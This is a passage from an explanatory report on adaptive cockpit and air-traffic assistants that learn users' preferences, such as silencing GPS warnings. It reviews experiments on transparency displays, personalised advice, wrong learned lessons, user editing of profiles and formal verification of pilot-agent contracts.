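If a permanent panel takes too much attention, a designer could show the explanation only when the pilot asks for it, as Vogl and colleagues suggest. But the pilot has to know when to ask. In NASA's trial, where pilots could always look further, showing them the chance of landing seemed to help with this. With the plainest display, they looked at other airports about equally often for low-risk and high-risk aircraft. When the display included the chance of landing, they looked about twice as often for the high-risk ones.

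Asking the system for information also takes effort. NASA's pilots most often asked for fewer menus, because they had to open several to evaluate one recommendation. Many wanted the airport weather on screen all the time and the right charts to appear along with the advice. During an approach, it may be practical to press a button once for information, but probably not four times.

This suggests that Ben's agent should keep the evidence one press away but always show the line "no GPS warnings below 100 m", because Carla would have no reason to ask for it.

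The software could also decide how much to show. Vogl and colleagues cite work by Akash and others on a controller that varies transparency in response to the operator's trust. They also propose using eye movements and other signals to judge workload, awareness and trust during flight, and adjusting the display to match. The display would show less as the pilot got busier.

Hiding information when the pilot is busy would demand less of her attention, but it would also give her another changing system to follow. If the line about GPS warnings disappeared, Carla would not know whether the agent had resumed the warnings or had hidden the line because she seemed too busy to read it. The software would also be most likely to hide information during a difficult approach, when an 80-metre error matters most, and it would rely on estimates of the pilot's state, which are still unreliable. It would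 be safer to let the software hide graphs and histories but never the current rule.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a simplified ship-collision task with an imperfect decision aid. People followed the aid's advice more and performed better when the instructions beforehand explained which features of the situation it considered, and they had nothing extra to read during the task. This gives some support for briefing pilots on a learning agent before takeoff.

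Leaving the operator uninformed can also do harm. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people without pilot training work with an automated pilot on a simulated sea patrol. Its more advanced version steered around armed ships by itself. When it occasionally could not find a safe route, it flew on towards the ships without any warning. People who didn't step in took damage, even though they spent about as much time looking at their control station as they did with the simpler version. The station showed no message about the failure.

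When there were many ships, 70.3 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about the situation with the simpler automated pilot, compared with 44.4 per cent with the advanced one. The two questions were different, though, so the one asked with the advanced pilot may have been harder. The finding that the software failed without warning is more useful. A short message when the software reached its limits would have taken far less attention than a permanent panel.

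### When the agent's rule can change

The rules behind the Army's automation stayed the same throughout the trial. Pilots learned how it worked in training and had a short practice run with each combination of display and handover. They therefore began the trial already knowing much of what the panel could show them about those rules, and could still rely on that knowledge when they had a plain display.

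Carla can't do this with Ben's agent, because the rule may have changed since she last flew the aircraft. A display of learned preferences may therefore be more worth reading than the Army panel was, but it would take at least as much effort to read. Neither trial suggests that pilots would find the LEIAS panel easy.

One weakness of the GPS line is that it doesn't tell Carla what to do. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) compared extra information with and without a recommendation. People studied the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their performance only when they had one. "No GPS warnings below 100 m; compare with lidar before descent" might therefore help Carla more than the first half alone. No trial has tested this with a learned preference.

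A good result would also look different from the one in NASA's trial, where it was reasonable for pilots to check less because the planner was giving its best advice. Ben's agent is withholding warnings that Carla may want, so a good display should make her check the GPS more often, at least for errors of that size. She might also trust the agent less after reading the display, and a trial that measured success by trust would then count a useful display as a failure.

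The Army's results on consent may carry over better than its results on the panel. If Ben's agent had asked him before it stopped giving the warnings, he would probably remember that they were off. That wouldn't help Carla, but before takeoff the agent could show her each warning it had learned to withhold and let her leave it off or restore it. With six preferences at most, this shouldn't take long. However, the Army's pilots had to remember their choices only for a ten-minute session, and Carla might need to remember hers several hours later, on the approach.

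## What happened when controllers were given advice fitted to their own habits?

Two European projects tested software closer to Ben's agent than the systems pilots used in the NASA and Army trials. It gave each air traffic controller advice that matched how that person had solved the same problem before. The second project also varied how much the display explained. The controllers were professionals who had to respond while the simulated traffic kept moving. They chose between several safe ways of keeping two aircraft apart, whereas Ben only decides whether he wants a warning, so the results are a better guide to how skilled people react to personalised advice than to how they react to alerts.

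The later project, MAHALO, was meant to provide much of what Carla needs. According to *A smart new system to support air traffic controllers*, the EU's project description on CORDIS, each controller would train the machine, which would then "inform the operator what it has learnt". The team planned to train it on controllers' solutions, eye movements and physiological signals. In *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control*, Westin, Hilburn and colleagues (2020) wanted the software to use what it had learnt about a controller when explaining its advice too. When it recommended something the controller would not have done, it would explain why its solution differed from the controller's and why it was better.

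### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Both projects studied conformance, or how closely the agent's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. MAHALO's *High-level questions* limits conformance to what an observer can see. If the software and the controller would both turn the same aircraft to the right, the advice is conformal, even if their reasons are completely different.

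The earlier project, MUFASA, tested personalised advice before anyone had built software to produce it. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how 16 experienced controllers first resolved conflicts in a simulator. A conflict is two aircraft on course to pass too close together. Each controller was given the same conflict four times without knowing it, and the researchers recorded the solutions and scripted them as advice. In a second simulation, the controller faced the conflict again and received either their own earlier solution or a colleague's, which was different but safe. The controllers believed that all the advice came from software.

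Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*). But they still rejected nearly a quarter of their own solutions (61 of 256), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, ran two smaller experiments in Sweden. In the first, five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a controller or a machine. They accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, which left little room for the label to affect acceptance. Some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they didn't agree with. The controllers rated the solutions labelled as human as safer and more like their own, although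 the solutions were the same. In the second, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 conformal pieces of advice and 12 of 18 non-conformal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Acceptance is therefore an unreliable sign of what someone wants. If Ben accepts a warning because he has no time to question it, LEIAS will infer that he wants more warnings like it.

### Three kinds of advice on three displays

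Westin, Borst and colleagues report MAHALO's main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Of the 34 controllers who took part, 32 provided usable data. The 18 in Italy had about 21 years' experience on average, and the 14 in Sweden had about 16.

Each controller first solved six different conflicts six times each, without help. The researchers rotated the traffic to disguise the repeats. Four to six weeks later, the controllers came back to supervise an agent that handled routine traffic and advised them on two of the six conflicts. Its advice was always to change the heading of one aircraft.

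Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. Group advice came from a neural network that had learned from many controllers' solutions. The network took in a picture of the conflict and chose among 16 ranges of turn, such as 11 to 15 degrees to the right. Optimised advice came from a reinforcement learning agent that did not use the controllers' habits. The agent adjusted an existing avoidance method in which aircraft repel each other like matching electric charges and are attracted to their destinations. The agent's goal was to keep the aircraft apart while lengthening their flight paths as little as possible.

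The researchers had meant to train a network on each controller as well, but 36 solutions per controller were too few, giving only about two examples for each of 16 ranges of turn if spread evenly. The group network had 720 solutions to learn from in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden. The team therefore looked for patterns in each controller's repeated choices and built the personal models by hand. Linköping University's *MAHALO* page confirms that these preferences came from conventional data analysis. However, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an interim account by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, describes the personal advice as an exact replay of the controller's earlier solution. In either case, the experiment tested how people respond to advice fitted to them, but did not test whether a machine can learn to fit it.

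The plainest display showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added a diagram around the aircraft, with green rings for speed and red zones for headings that would take it too close to other traffic. The third also had a short text about the solution, including the target separation, which is how far apart the two aircraft would be at their closest.

Every controller worked through all nine combinations of advice and display for both conflicts, 18 runs in total. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. In Sweden they could also reject the advice and deal with the other aircraft.

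### Which advice did they prefer?

The table shows how controllers rated their agreement with the advice, from 0 to 100, and how far they moved the separation away from the advised target. Distances are averages in nautical miles.

| Trial and conflict | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement | Change to the advised separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Personal and group | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
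| Italy, B | No significant overall difference | No significant overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | Group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Optimised | Largest for optimised |

In both Swedish conflicts, personal advice was one of the two kinds of advice controllers agreed with most, but it never had the highest agreement on its own. Its best result was in Sweden's conflict A, where controllers generally accepted it unchanged and responded to it faster than to group advice (p = .003). They agreed with the optimised advice about as much, but often adjusted it slightly.

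In Italy's conflict A, controllers agreed more with optimised advice than with personal advice, which was modelled on them (p = .028). With the plainest display, they even rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was (p = .005).

Westin and colleagues offer two explanations. The personal models were unstable, because each was based on six solutions to a conflict and most controllers varied their choice of aircraft, direction or distance. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, because the researchers had given the agent different options. In Italy, the advice came about 20 seconds into the run and was for a turn of around 15 degrees, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds, with a target separation of more than ten miles. The Italian controllers may simply have liked an early, small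 turn.

The trial compared rough personal models with two different optimisers, so it doesn't give a general ranking of personal and optimised advice. The type of advice affected workload ratings for only one of the four conflicts, Italy's B, and even there the difference between personal and optimised advice could have been due to chance (p = .072). The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded the project, nevertheless lists lower perceived workload among MAHALO's benefits.

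### Should a good explanation sometimes lower agreement?

The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice when the display explained more. The display had no significant main effect, and agreement tended to be lower with displays that explained more.

Westin and colleagues think this happened because the fuller displays made it easier to compare the target separation with the controller's own preference. Suppose a controller likes to leave ten miles and the advice aims for 6.6. With only a heading line, the controller sees a reasonable turn and may well accept it. When text accompanying the same advice gives the 6.6-mile target, the controller sees that it is less than they prefer and widens the turn.

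They conclude that transparency should raise agreement with good advice and lower it with poor advice. Because the quality of advice depends partly on the person, they would judge a display by whether it helps people understand the advice and decide if it suits the situation.

If this is right, fuller displays should put off controllers whose preferences are far from the advice, but not those whose preferences are close to it. If the displays were merely cluttered or tiring, both groups should respond less well. The researchers checked this for the optimised advice by dividing the controllers into two halves by how far their usual separation was from the advice's target.

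Controllers in the closer half generally responded as well or better when the display showed more, while those in the farther half generally responded less well. For Italy's conflict B with the fullest display, the typical controller in the closer half left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the farther half changed it by 2.57 miles. For conflict A, the farther half agreed more than the closer half when the display showed only the heading line (p = .031). With the text, the closer half agreed more, but this difference was not significant (p = .094).

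This supports the argument only weakly. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts allow 84 comparisons between the halves, and about four would reach significance by chance. The paper reports 11 significant differences, ten of which favour the closer half. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the measures overlap, so the differences aren't independent evidence. The halves also differed little. For Italy's conflict B, "farther" meant little more than a mile from the target.

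The results for personal advice are harder to reconcile with the argument. For Italy's conflict B, agreement with personal advice fell as the display showed more, while agreement with group advice rose. If the personal advice had matched what controllers wanted, explaining it should not have put them off. Either the personal models were a poor match, which is quite likely with six solutions each, or the fuller displays had some other drawback.

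There is also little evidence that the displays improved understanding. Controllers used a six-point scale to rate how well they understood the advice, and fuller displays did not significantly raise the ratings. In Sweden, at least three-quarters of the ratings for personal advice were already 5 or 6 with the heading line alone. For Italy's conflict A, the closer half rated their understanding of the fully explained advice higher than the other half did, although both halves had the same kind of text. Some controllers may have been rating how sensible they found the advice. Asking them to predict what the software would advise next would have been a better test.

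The experiment also can't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because it included no deliberately bad advice. A controller who widens the gap from 6.6 to 9 miles is following a preference rather than correcting an error.

Controllers can also be wrong to disagree with advice. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws on MAHALO and a similar project, ARTIMATION. In ARTIMATION, 11 controllers and 10 students saw advice by itself, with a heat map of possible solutions, or with a data-based story explaining it. The paper reports that users rejected some valid solutions only because they didn't match the users' own way of deciding. The experts also expected explanations to be more useful for planning than for urgent work.

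### Is transparency unnecessary when the advice fits?

In another set of guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) take the results further. They conclude that MAHALO's findings suggest the greatest benefit comes from highly personalised advice with little explanation. They write that the system doesn't need transparency as long as it is doing the right thing.

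The difficulty is that the guidelines treat advice that matches the operator as "the right thing". Ben's agent matches Ben when it keeps quiet about an 80-metre GPS error during a descent, even though this may be dangerous. The guidelines also say that explanations are most valuable when the system and the operator disagree, and that a system should explain itself when it goes against the operator's preferences. Ben's agent is following his preferences, so under this rule it would not have to explain its silence. Ben would be unlikely to ask about it, either, because he expects the silence.

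Westin warns that personalised systems can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. In the MUFASA follow-up, Westin and colleagues suggest using this effect. New software would begin by matching the operator's own solutions, then gradually move towards better ones as trust grew, until it worked more like a trainer. This might be a good way to introduce an assistant, but operators would need to know when it had stopped copying them. Otherwise they might accept a new solution because they had come to trust the software while it was copying them.

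### What inconsistent choices do to a learned preference

A personal model is also less useful when the controller is inconsistent. Suppose a controller turns an aircraft 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. Both turns work, but a model that averaged them would recommend 0 degrees, leaving the aircraft flying straight into the conflict. A model that chooses between categories, as MAHALO's network did, avoids this error but still has no basis for recommending one direction over the other.

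Even mild inconsistency in controllers' own choices could explain many of the rejections in MUFASA. Suppose a controller turns right 85 per cent of the time and left otherwise. Software that always advised a right turn would differ from the controller's choice 15 per cent of the time. Software that replayed one of the controller's past solutions at random would differ 25.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). That is close to the rejection rate in MUFASA, but it doesn't prove that inconsistency caused the rejections, because controllers will often accept a solution they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

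With only six examples, a model may also get a controller's preference wrong. If a controller turns right 70 per cent of the time and each choice is independent, six solutions will be split evenly between left and right about 19 per cent of the time, and will be mostly left turns about 7 per cent of the time.

How consistent people appear also depends on what the researcher compares. In the MUFASA follow-up, all 14 controllers solved the same conflict four times, and only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin and colleagues found more consistency when they looked at whether the aircraft a controller moved first went behind the other one or in front of it. Seven controllers consistently sent it behind and four in front, while three did each twice. The researchers suspect that MUFASA may have based some of its supposedly personal advice on the wrong pattern.

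Ben's record is ambiguous in the same way. It looks slightly inconsistent when sorted by the size of the GPS error, as in LEIAS, but perfectly consistent when sorted by phase of flight. His two acceptances in cruise are the best evidence of what he wants, though LEIAS would treat them as noise.

Machines can learn such habits when people are consistent enough. In earlier work that Westin and colleagues summarise, van Rooijen and others trained a separate network for each of 12 novices. These networks predicted the novices' solutions better than networks trained on the whole group, and they worked best for the most consistent novices. A display of a learned preference should therefore show how consistent the pilot has been, preferably for each type of situation.

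### The displays explained the advice but not the profile

None of MAHALO's three displays showed controllers what the software had concluded about them, so in Lyons's terms the displays offered no transparency about the operator. The diagram showed the traffic, which Bonelli and colleagues call domain transparency, and the text described the solution, which they call agent transparency. A controller could read that two aircraft would pass nine miles apart, but the displays didn't show that the software had recorded nine miles as that controller's preference, or what evidence it had used.

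The project's final summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, says that MAHALO created a system that learns from the individual operator and gives the operator insight into what it has learnt. This repeats the original objective almost word for word. But the same summary acknowledges that the team built the personal models synthetically. It says the interface presented current and future traffic, intended manoeuvres and rule-based reasons, but does not list a profile of the controller.

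The 2023 guidelines still leave this kind of personal explanation to future systems, which would first have to develop an understanding of their users. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* presents a more recent design for a runway assistant, which also gives reasons for particular suggestions. Controllers can open successive layers of text about each change to the order of arrivals and departures.

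A profile could have exposed one of MAHALO's mistakes. The advice always moved a single aircraft, but four of the 14 controllers in the MUFASA follow-up had solved the conflict by turning both. Personalized advice could never match a controller who works that way. The heading line would have shown such a controller only a solution that seemed slightly wrong. A line reading "you usually turn one aircraft and leave about nine miles" would have shown them what the model had got wrong.

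Handovers are also an argument against personalising at all. Westin and colleagues point out that when controllers hand traffic over to one another, the next person has to understand what the last one was doing and why. Carla has the same problem when she takes over Ben's aircraft. Westin suggests that uniform ways of working may suit the flight deck better than individual ones.

After MAHALO, Westin and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the software looks for the best solution but controllers can adjust some of its settings, starting with the separation distance. For GPS warnings, this would mean going back to a knob that the pilot sets within limits the designer chooses. Carla could see where Ben had left it and turn it back, but she would have to remember to check.

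## Can a pilot notice and correct a wrong lesson?

If Ben leaves a knob in the wrong place, Carla can at least assume that somebody put it there. An adaptive system can learn a wrong preference that nobody chose. A learned preference can also be dangerous even when it accurately records what Ben wants.

### Five kinds of wrong lesson

| What went wrong | Cockpit case | Who could spot it |
|---|---|---|
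| The agent misread a response | Ben rejects a lidar warning to clear the screen while he answers air traffic control. The agent learns that he doesn't want lidar warnings. | Ben, if the display reminds him when he rejected it |
| The habit held in only one context | Ana spends a month on routes with heavy jamming and rejects GPS warnings because she already knows about the problem. Back on quiet routes, the agent says nothing about an error that would be news to her. | Ana, if she can see which flights the lesson came from |
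| The preference has changed | Ben used to fly mostly over open country. He now lands between tall buildings and wants to hear about smaller errors. | Ben, if he remembers that the warnings are off |
| The preference is another pilot's | Carla takes over Ben's aircraft and gets the warnings he wanted. | Carla, if the display names Ben |
| The preference is unsafe | Ben really doesn't want to hear about an 80-metre GPS error on approach, and the agent has learned this correctly. | Probably not Ben, because the display matches what he wants |

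Owners of the Nest, an early learning thermostat that builds a heating and cooling schedule from people's adjustments, ran into several of these problems. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes interviews with 23 people in 19 American households that had installed one. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter during a visit, and the thermostat treated this as a new routine. Another entered his schedule by hand so that the thermostat wouldn't learn from relatives who, in his view, set the temperature too high or too low. Several people found that it had just memorised their adjustments. They had made many of these for comfort, so the resulting schedule didn't give them the energy savings they had hoped for.

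### Why an agent that stops warning may stop learning

Judging from the published design of LEIAS, a mistaken preference for silence should be much harder to undo than a mistaken preference for warnings, though Ganeriwala and colleagues don't report that this happened.

In that design, the agent learns from the pilot's answers to its warnings. Suppose its scores for warning and not warning about small GPS errors both start at 0, and Ana rejects the first warning because she is busy. With the illustrative learning rate of 0.3, the score for warning falls to −0.30 and the other stays at 0. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring action will now stop giving these warnings. Ana then has nothing to accept or reject, so neither score changes again. A lower learning rate wouldn't prevent this, because any drop puts the score for warning below 0.

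If the agent instead wrongly learns to warn, the next unwanted warning gives Ana a chance to reject it. Over a long period, the wrong lessons that remain should therefore tend to be ones that keep the agent silent.

Exploration can correct the wrong lesson, but slowly. If the agent tries a warning on 5 per cent of occasions, the next warning will take 20 errors on average, or ten hours of flying if an error of this size arises twice an hour. There is a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that Ana will have had no warning by then. If she accepts the warning when it comes, its score rises to 0.09 and the warnings resume. If she is busy and clears it again, she faces another long wait.

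Ben's score of −0.96, from ten rejections in a row, would need two acceptances, which would take 20 hours on average. With Boltzmann selection, he could wait far longer, because the agent tries actions with worse scores less often. At a temperature of 0.1, Ana's agent would still warn her about 5 per cent of the time, but Ben's would warn him only about once in 15,000 errors, or once in roughly 7,400 hours. Switching exploration off in flight would make either agent easier to predict, but neither would ever warn its pilot again.

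The LEIAS experiment could not have exposed this problem, because the scripted pilot scored silences as well as warnings. If Ana scored silences too, two unwanted ones would lower her score for not warning from 0 to −0.51, below the −0.30 for warning. The agent would start warning her again after about an hour instead of ten hours.

*The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) describes the same kind of loop in other software. If a film service wrongly infers that someone likes only science fiction and offers nothing else, that person can only choose science fiction, which seems to confirm the mistake. The paper also describes a "moving target", where the software is right at first but its behaviour changes what the person wants. Once the warnings stop, Ben might start checking lidar himself, or he might forget that GPS errors happen.

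Nest tested a new version of its scheduling software on old records from homes whose owners had switched off the thermostat's learning soon after installation. In other homes, people's adjustments were partly reactions to the schedule the thermostat had already learned, so they were a poorer guide to what people wanted.

As one remedy, Ontañón and Zhu suggest a neutral period, in which the software collects data before it adapts. A cockpit agent could give every middle-band warning for the first 20 errors and only then act on the answers. At two errors an hour, Ben would get ten hours of warnings he may not want for each sensor and band. The neutral period would protect Ana from a single hurried rejection, but it wouldn't help if her preference changed a year later. Ontañón and Zhu also call for more research on whether preferences measured in a neutral setting still hold in a different one.

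### Would anyone notice?

Once the warnings have stopped, the display may be the pilot's only sign that they are off. The thermostat study suggests that people are slow to notice when a learning device stops doing something. One woman discovered that her thermostat had failed for several days to detect that the house was empty, so the air conditioning had kept running during the hottest week, even though this feature was her favourite. Yang and Newman also found that once people had settled on a schedule, they paid less attention to it and to the record of their energy use. Owners can eventually tell that something is wrong from a hot house or a large bill, but Carla gets no such hint from a missing GPS warning unless the error causes trouble.

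Experience may not help much either. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio that chose songs and adjusted to their feedback. Everyone learned how to use the controls. About half were also taught for 15 minutes how the radio worked, such as how it decided that two artists were similar. This group understood the radio better, both straight after the lesson and five days later. Using the radio for five days did not significantly improve either group's understanding.

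It did make the people without the extra lesson more confident in their own explanation of the radio. Their average confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a scale of 1 to 7, almost matching the 5.3 of the people who had been taught. So after a few months with Ben's agent, Carla could feel sure she understands it and still be wrong.

The lesson could easily be included in pilot training, but by itself it may not help pilots much in correcting the system. How well people understood the radio at the end did not predict how satisfied they were with its music. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in their answers. The lesson also covered how the radio worked in general, whereas Carla needs to find one mistake in what a particular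 agent has learned.

A pilot might have a better chance of noticing and correcting a wrong lesson if she can see the situation for herself. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), people decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. In one phase, with 90 participants, the software's advice was wrong in 40 per cent of cases, always under a particular weather condition, and nobody told the participants about this weakness. Some saw only charts of the proposed landing, while others first saw the satellite positions, the dust storms and the angle of entry.

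People who saw these conditions followed wrong advice significantly less often. Those who also had to answer questions about the conditions did best, though they still agreed with the software about 40 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They reported more mental effort, and they had no time limit. For Carla, the equivalent would be the raw comparison between GPS, lidar and the inertial unit. She would have to look at it to see an 80-metre error that the agent has learned not to report.

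None of the studies cited here planted a wrong learned preference in a cockpit agent and measured whether pilots found it. The Mars experiment planted a fault in the advice, and its participants were members of the public. In the robot study by Losey's group, the experimenters secretly stopped an arm from learning which cup to pick up. Some participants noticed, but they had just taught the robot that preference and were waiting for it to learn. Carla would have to notice, while flying, that an agent had learned a wrong lesson from somebody else.

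### A helicopter that showed its guesses about the crew

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes a cockpit display that let pilots correct the software's inferences about them. The display was part of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army project to build an electronic crew member for an attack and scout helicopter. The software inferred what the crew were doing and rearranged the displays to suit.

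The system compared the crew's actions with a model of the mission. If the pilots suddenly took evasive action and swung their weapons round, it could infer that someone was shooting at them, even if no sensor had detected the threat. It might then replace the navigation symbols on the map with symbols for threats. If the guess was wrong, the crew could lose information they were still using.

Four small lighted buttons on each pilot's panel showed the software's guesses in words. One showed the current part of the mission, and the other three showed the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the software. A pilot who disagreed with a guess could press a button to override it and enter a different one.

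Eight Army pilots tried the system in a full mission simulator in 1998, after about 25 hours of training each. They rated the usefulness of the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, where 4 meant "of considerable use", although some complained of too little training with them. They thought the software frequently recognised when they meant to respond to a threat, but occasionally assumed this when they meant to fly past. All eight still kept every automatic display function on throughout the full missions, even though they could have turned any of them off.

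Miller suggests that the buttons and the software's predictable behaviour may have made pilots more tolerant of its mistakes. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. Pilots flew either with the whole associate or without it, so nobody used the software without the buttons. The simulator version also inferred intent for only one kind of task, and the published ratings don't show how often pilots caught a wrong guess.

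The buttons were also easier for pilots to check than a display of learned preferences would be. They showed what the software thought the pilot was doing at that moment, which the pilot already knew. Carla doesn't know what Ben wanted last month. The format could still suit her well, because a button reading "GPS warnings off below 100 m" would tell her the rule, and pressing it would bring the warnings back. With six preferences, the panel might need six buttons, or a single button that showed only the rules that were withholding something at the time.

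### When people edit what the software has learned

A button that restores a warning is a simple way to edit what the system has learned. Research on more elaborate editing tools, most of it using software that sorts text, has produced mixed results.

In a 2015 study by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 77 people spent half an hour improving a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball and had started with only ten labelled examples. One group could correct the program only by putting messages in the right folder. The other group could also see which words it relied on, add or remove words, and drag a bar to change how much a word counted.

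The group with the editor scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the program worked. Each of their corrections improved the program about twice as much as the other group's did, and their programs finished with an average accuracy score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.77. But the group without the editor sorted an average of 182 messages, compared with 47. When the researchers later retrained both groups' programs using every word in the sorted messages, the programs from the group without the editor scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87.

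Direct correction therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce, as they are for Ben, who has answered only 12 warnings in the band and shouldn't have to sit through 182. Even with the editor, most people missed that the program also favoured whichever folder held more messages, although the screen explained this. A pilot might similarly learn which warnings are off without realising that the latest few answers count for much more than the rest.

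Ten graduate students had less success with a personalised news service in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007). They could see and change the list of keywords the service had learned from their reading. The service recommended fewer relevant articles than a version with no editor, and the articles the students picked for their reports were also less relevant (75 per cent, compared with 87 per cent). The researchers had expected editing to improve the recommendations, especially since the list of articles updated after every change.

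The worst result came from a student who deleted 15 keywords and added one: only 30 per cent of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant. Two students on the same topic who changed nothing got 94 and 100 per cent. Deleting a keyword seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding one. This estimate is rough because the study had only ten people, and students who began with poor recommendations may have had more reason to edit their profiles. Still, in *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky reach a similar conclusion about another news service and advise caution with profiles that users can change. Ahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which editing could improve a poor profile but usually damaged a good one.

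The students also seemed to trust the order of the recommendations about as much as in the version without an editor, even though their own edits had made the order worse. A pilot who edits an agent could get even less feedback. A student who deletes a useful keyword at least sees the list of articles change, but if Carla turns off a useful warning, the screen may look the same until there is an error. It would be sensible to let her restore a warning with one press but require a second step to remove one.

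### Controls and what they cost

Carla's correction also has to last. If she set the score for warning to +1 by hand, two hurried rejections would push it below zero again. Kulesza and colleagues had a similar problem in their message sorter, where new examples would gradually have outweighed a user's correction. They solved it by recalculating the correction whenever new examples arrived, so it kept its relative weight. In a cockpit, the agent could store Carla's choice separately and follow it until someone changed it. However, the agent would then stop adapting in that band, and the setting would work like a manual knob.

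If the system asked for approval before applying a new preference, a single rejection could not silence anything by itself. In the trial of the workload panel, Vogl and colleagues found that pilots had better situation awareness when they decided on each handover themselves. The question should include the evidence, for example "You rejected three GPS warnings, all in descents. Turn them off?" Ben might then realise that he had rejected them only because he was busy. Approval could also expire after three months, which would catch some preferences that had changed. With six preferences, Ben would get about 24 questions a year, and he might come to answer them as hastily as he answers the warnings. He would probably also approve the unsafe preference, because it is what he wants.

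A list of withheld warnings would give a silent agent the feedback it lacks. After landing, Ben could read that the agent had withheld warnings about six GPS errors, the largest 92 metres, and mark each decision as right or wrong. He would then be doing what the scripted pilot did in the LEIAS experiment. But at two errors an hour, six hours of flying would produce 12 entries to read at the end of a long day, and the thermostat owners lost interest when much less was asked of them. Ben would also be judging each withheld warning after a safe landing, when even a risky decision to withhold one may look reasonable.

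The message sorter had an unlimited undo button, so people could experiment without fear of spoiling it. To offer the same, an agent like LEIAS would need to record every answer, because each score blends many answers together. Ben would also have to know which lesson was wrong to undo it. He could reset the agent without knowing this, but he would lose the good lessons too and get all his old nuisance warnings back.

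Designers also need to decide how an agent should behave after a reset. If all its scores return to 0, warning and silence score equally, and one rejection could start the problem again. It would be safer for a reset to turn every warning on. The display should also show what the reset has changed. One thermostat owner deleted the temporary settings his device had memorised, then found that it had stopped learning from him. He never discovered why and thought it was probably his own fault.

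Separate profiles would keep Ben's lessons out of Carla's flights. If Ben and Carla share the flying equally, each profile would receive half as many answers, so the agent would take longer to learn about either of them. They would also have to identify themselves before each flight, and if the wrong profile were loaded, the agent would apply one pilot's lessons to the other.

A cautious rule for two-person crews would let the agent withhold a warning only if both pilots had approved this, but it would remove much of the benefit of learning. If half of all pilots want a particular warning and crews form at random, the warning will stay on for 75 per cent of crews.

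All of these controls rely on a pilot to notice something or make a good choice. A fixed limit relies on neither, so it is the best protection against an unsafe preference. LEIAS already has one, since it always warns about errors in the top band. But that limit depends only on the size of the error, and an 80-metre GPS error matters far more between buildings than in cruise. A designer could lower the limit for the last ten minutes of a flight, so that an error that size always triggered a warning, whatever Ben had taught the agent. But Ben would then get some warnings he dislikes at his busiest time, and he might well go back to clearing them without reading them.

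## Can the exchange between pilot and agent be verified, and what do regulators require?

A fixed limit on learning protects pilots only if the software obeys it in every situation, and test flights can cover only a few. The developers of LEIAS and its predecessor therefore also used formal verification, in which engineers describe a system mathematically and a program searches the description for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. The developers included the pilot in the description, so they could check the exchange between pilot and agent as well as the software.

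### Contracts for the pilot and the agent

The earlier agent did not learn. Bhattacharyya and colleagues described its system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for a computer system's parts and the connections between them. The parts included the three position sensors, the agent and the pilot.

They then used an add-on called AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment) to write contracts for the pilot and the agent. A contract states what a part may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. AGREE checks whether the guarantees together imply the rules the whole team should follow. It doesn't analyze the inner workings of each part, which keeps the check manageable for large systems.

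The agent guarantees that it will keep using the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that the sensor is unreliable and a reliable one is available. The pilot "guarantees" to answer every message about an unreliable sensor by agreeing or disagreeing. Nobody can program a pilot to do this, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat it as expected behaviour that simulator trials could check. The interface can enforce some such expectations, for example by greying out the button for aborting a landing when the aircraft isn't landing.

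As written, the pilot's guarantee also means that the pilot answers only when the agent has just flagged a sensor. In this model, Carla therefore cannot object when the agent gives no warning.

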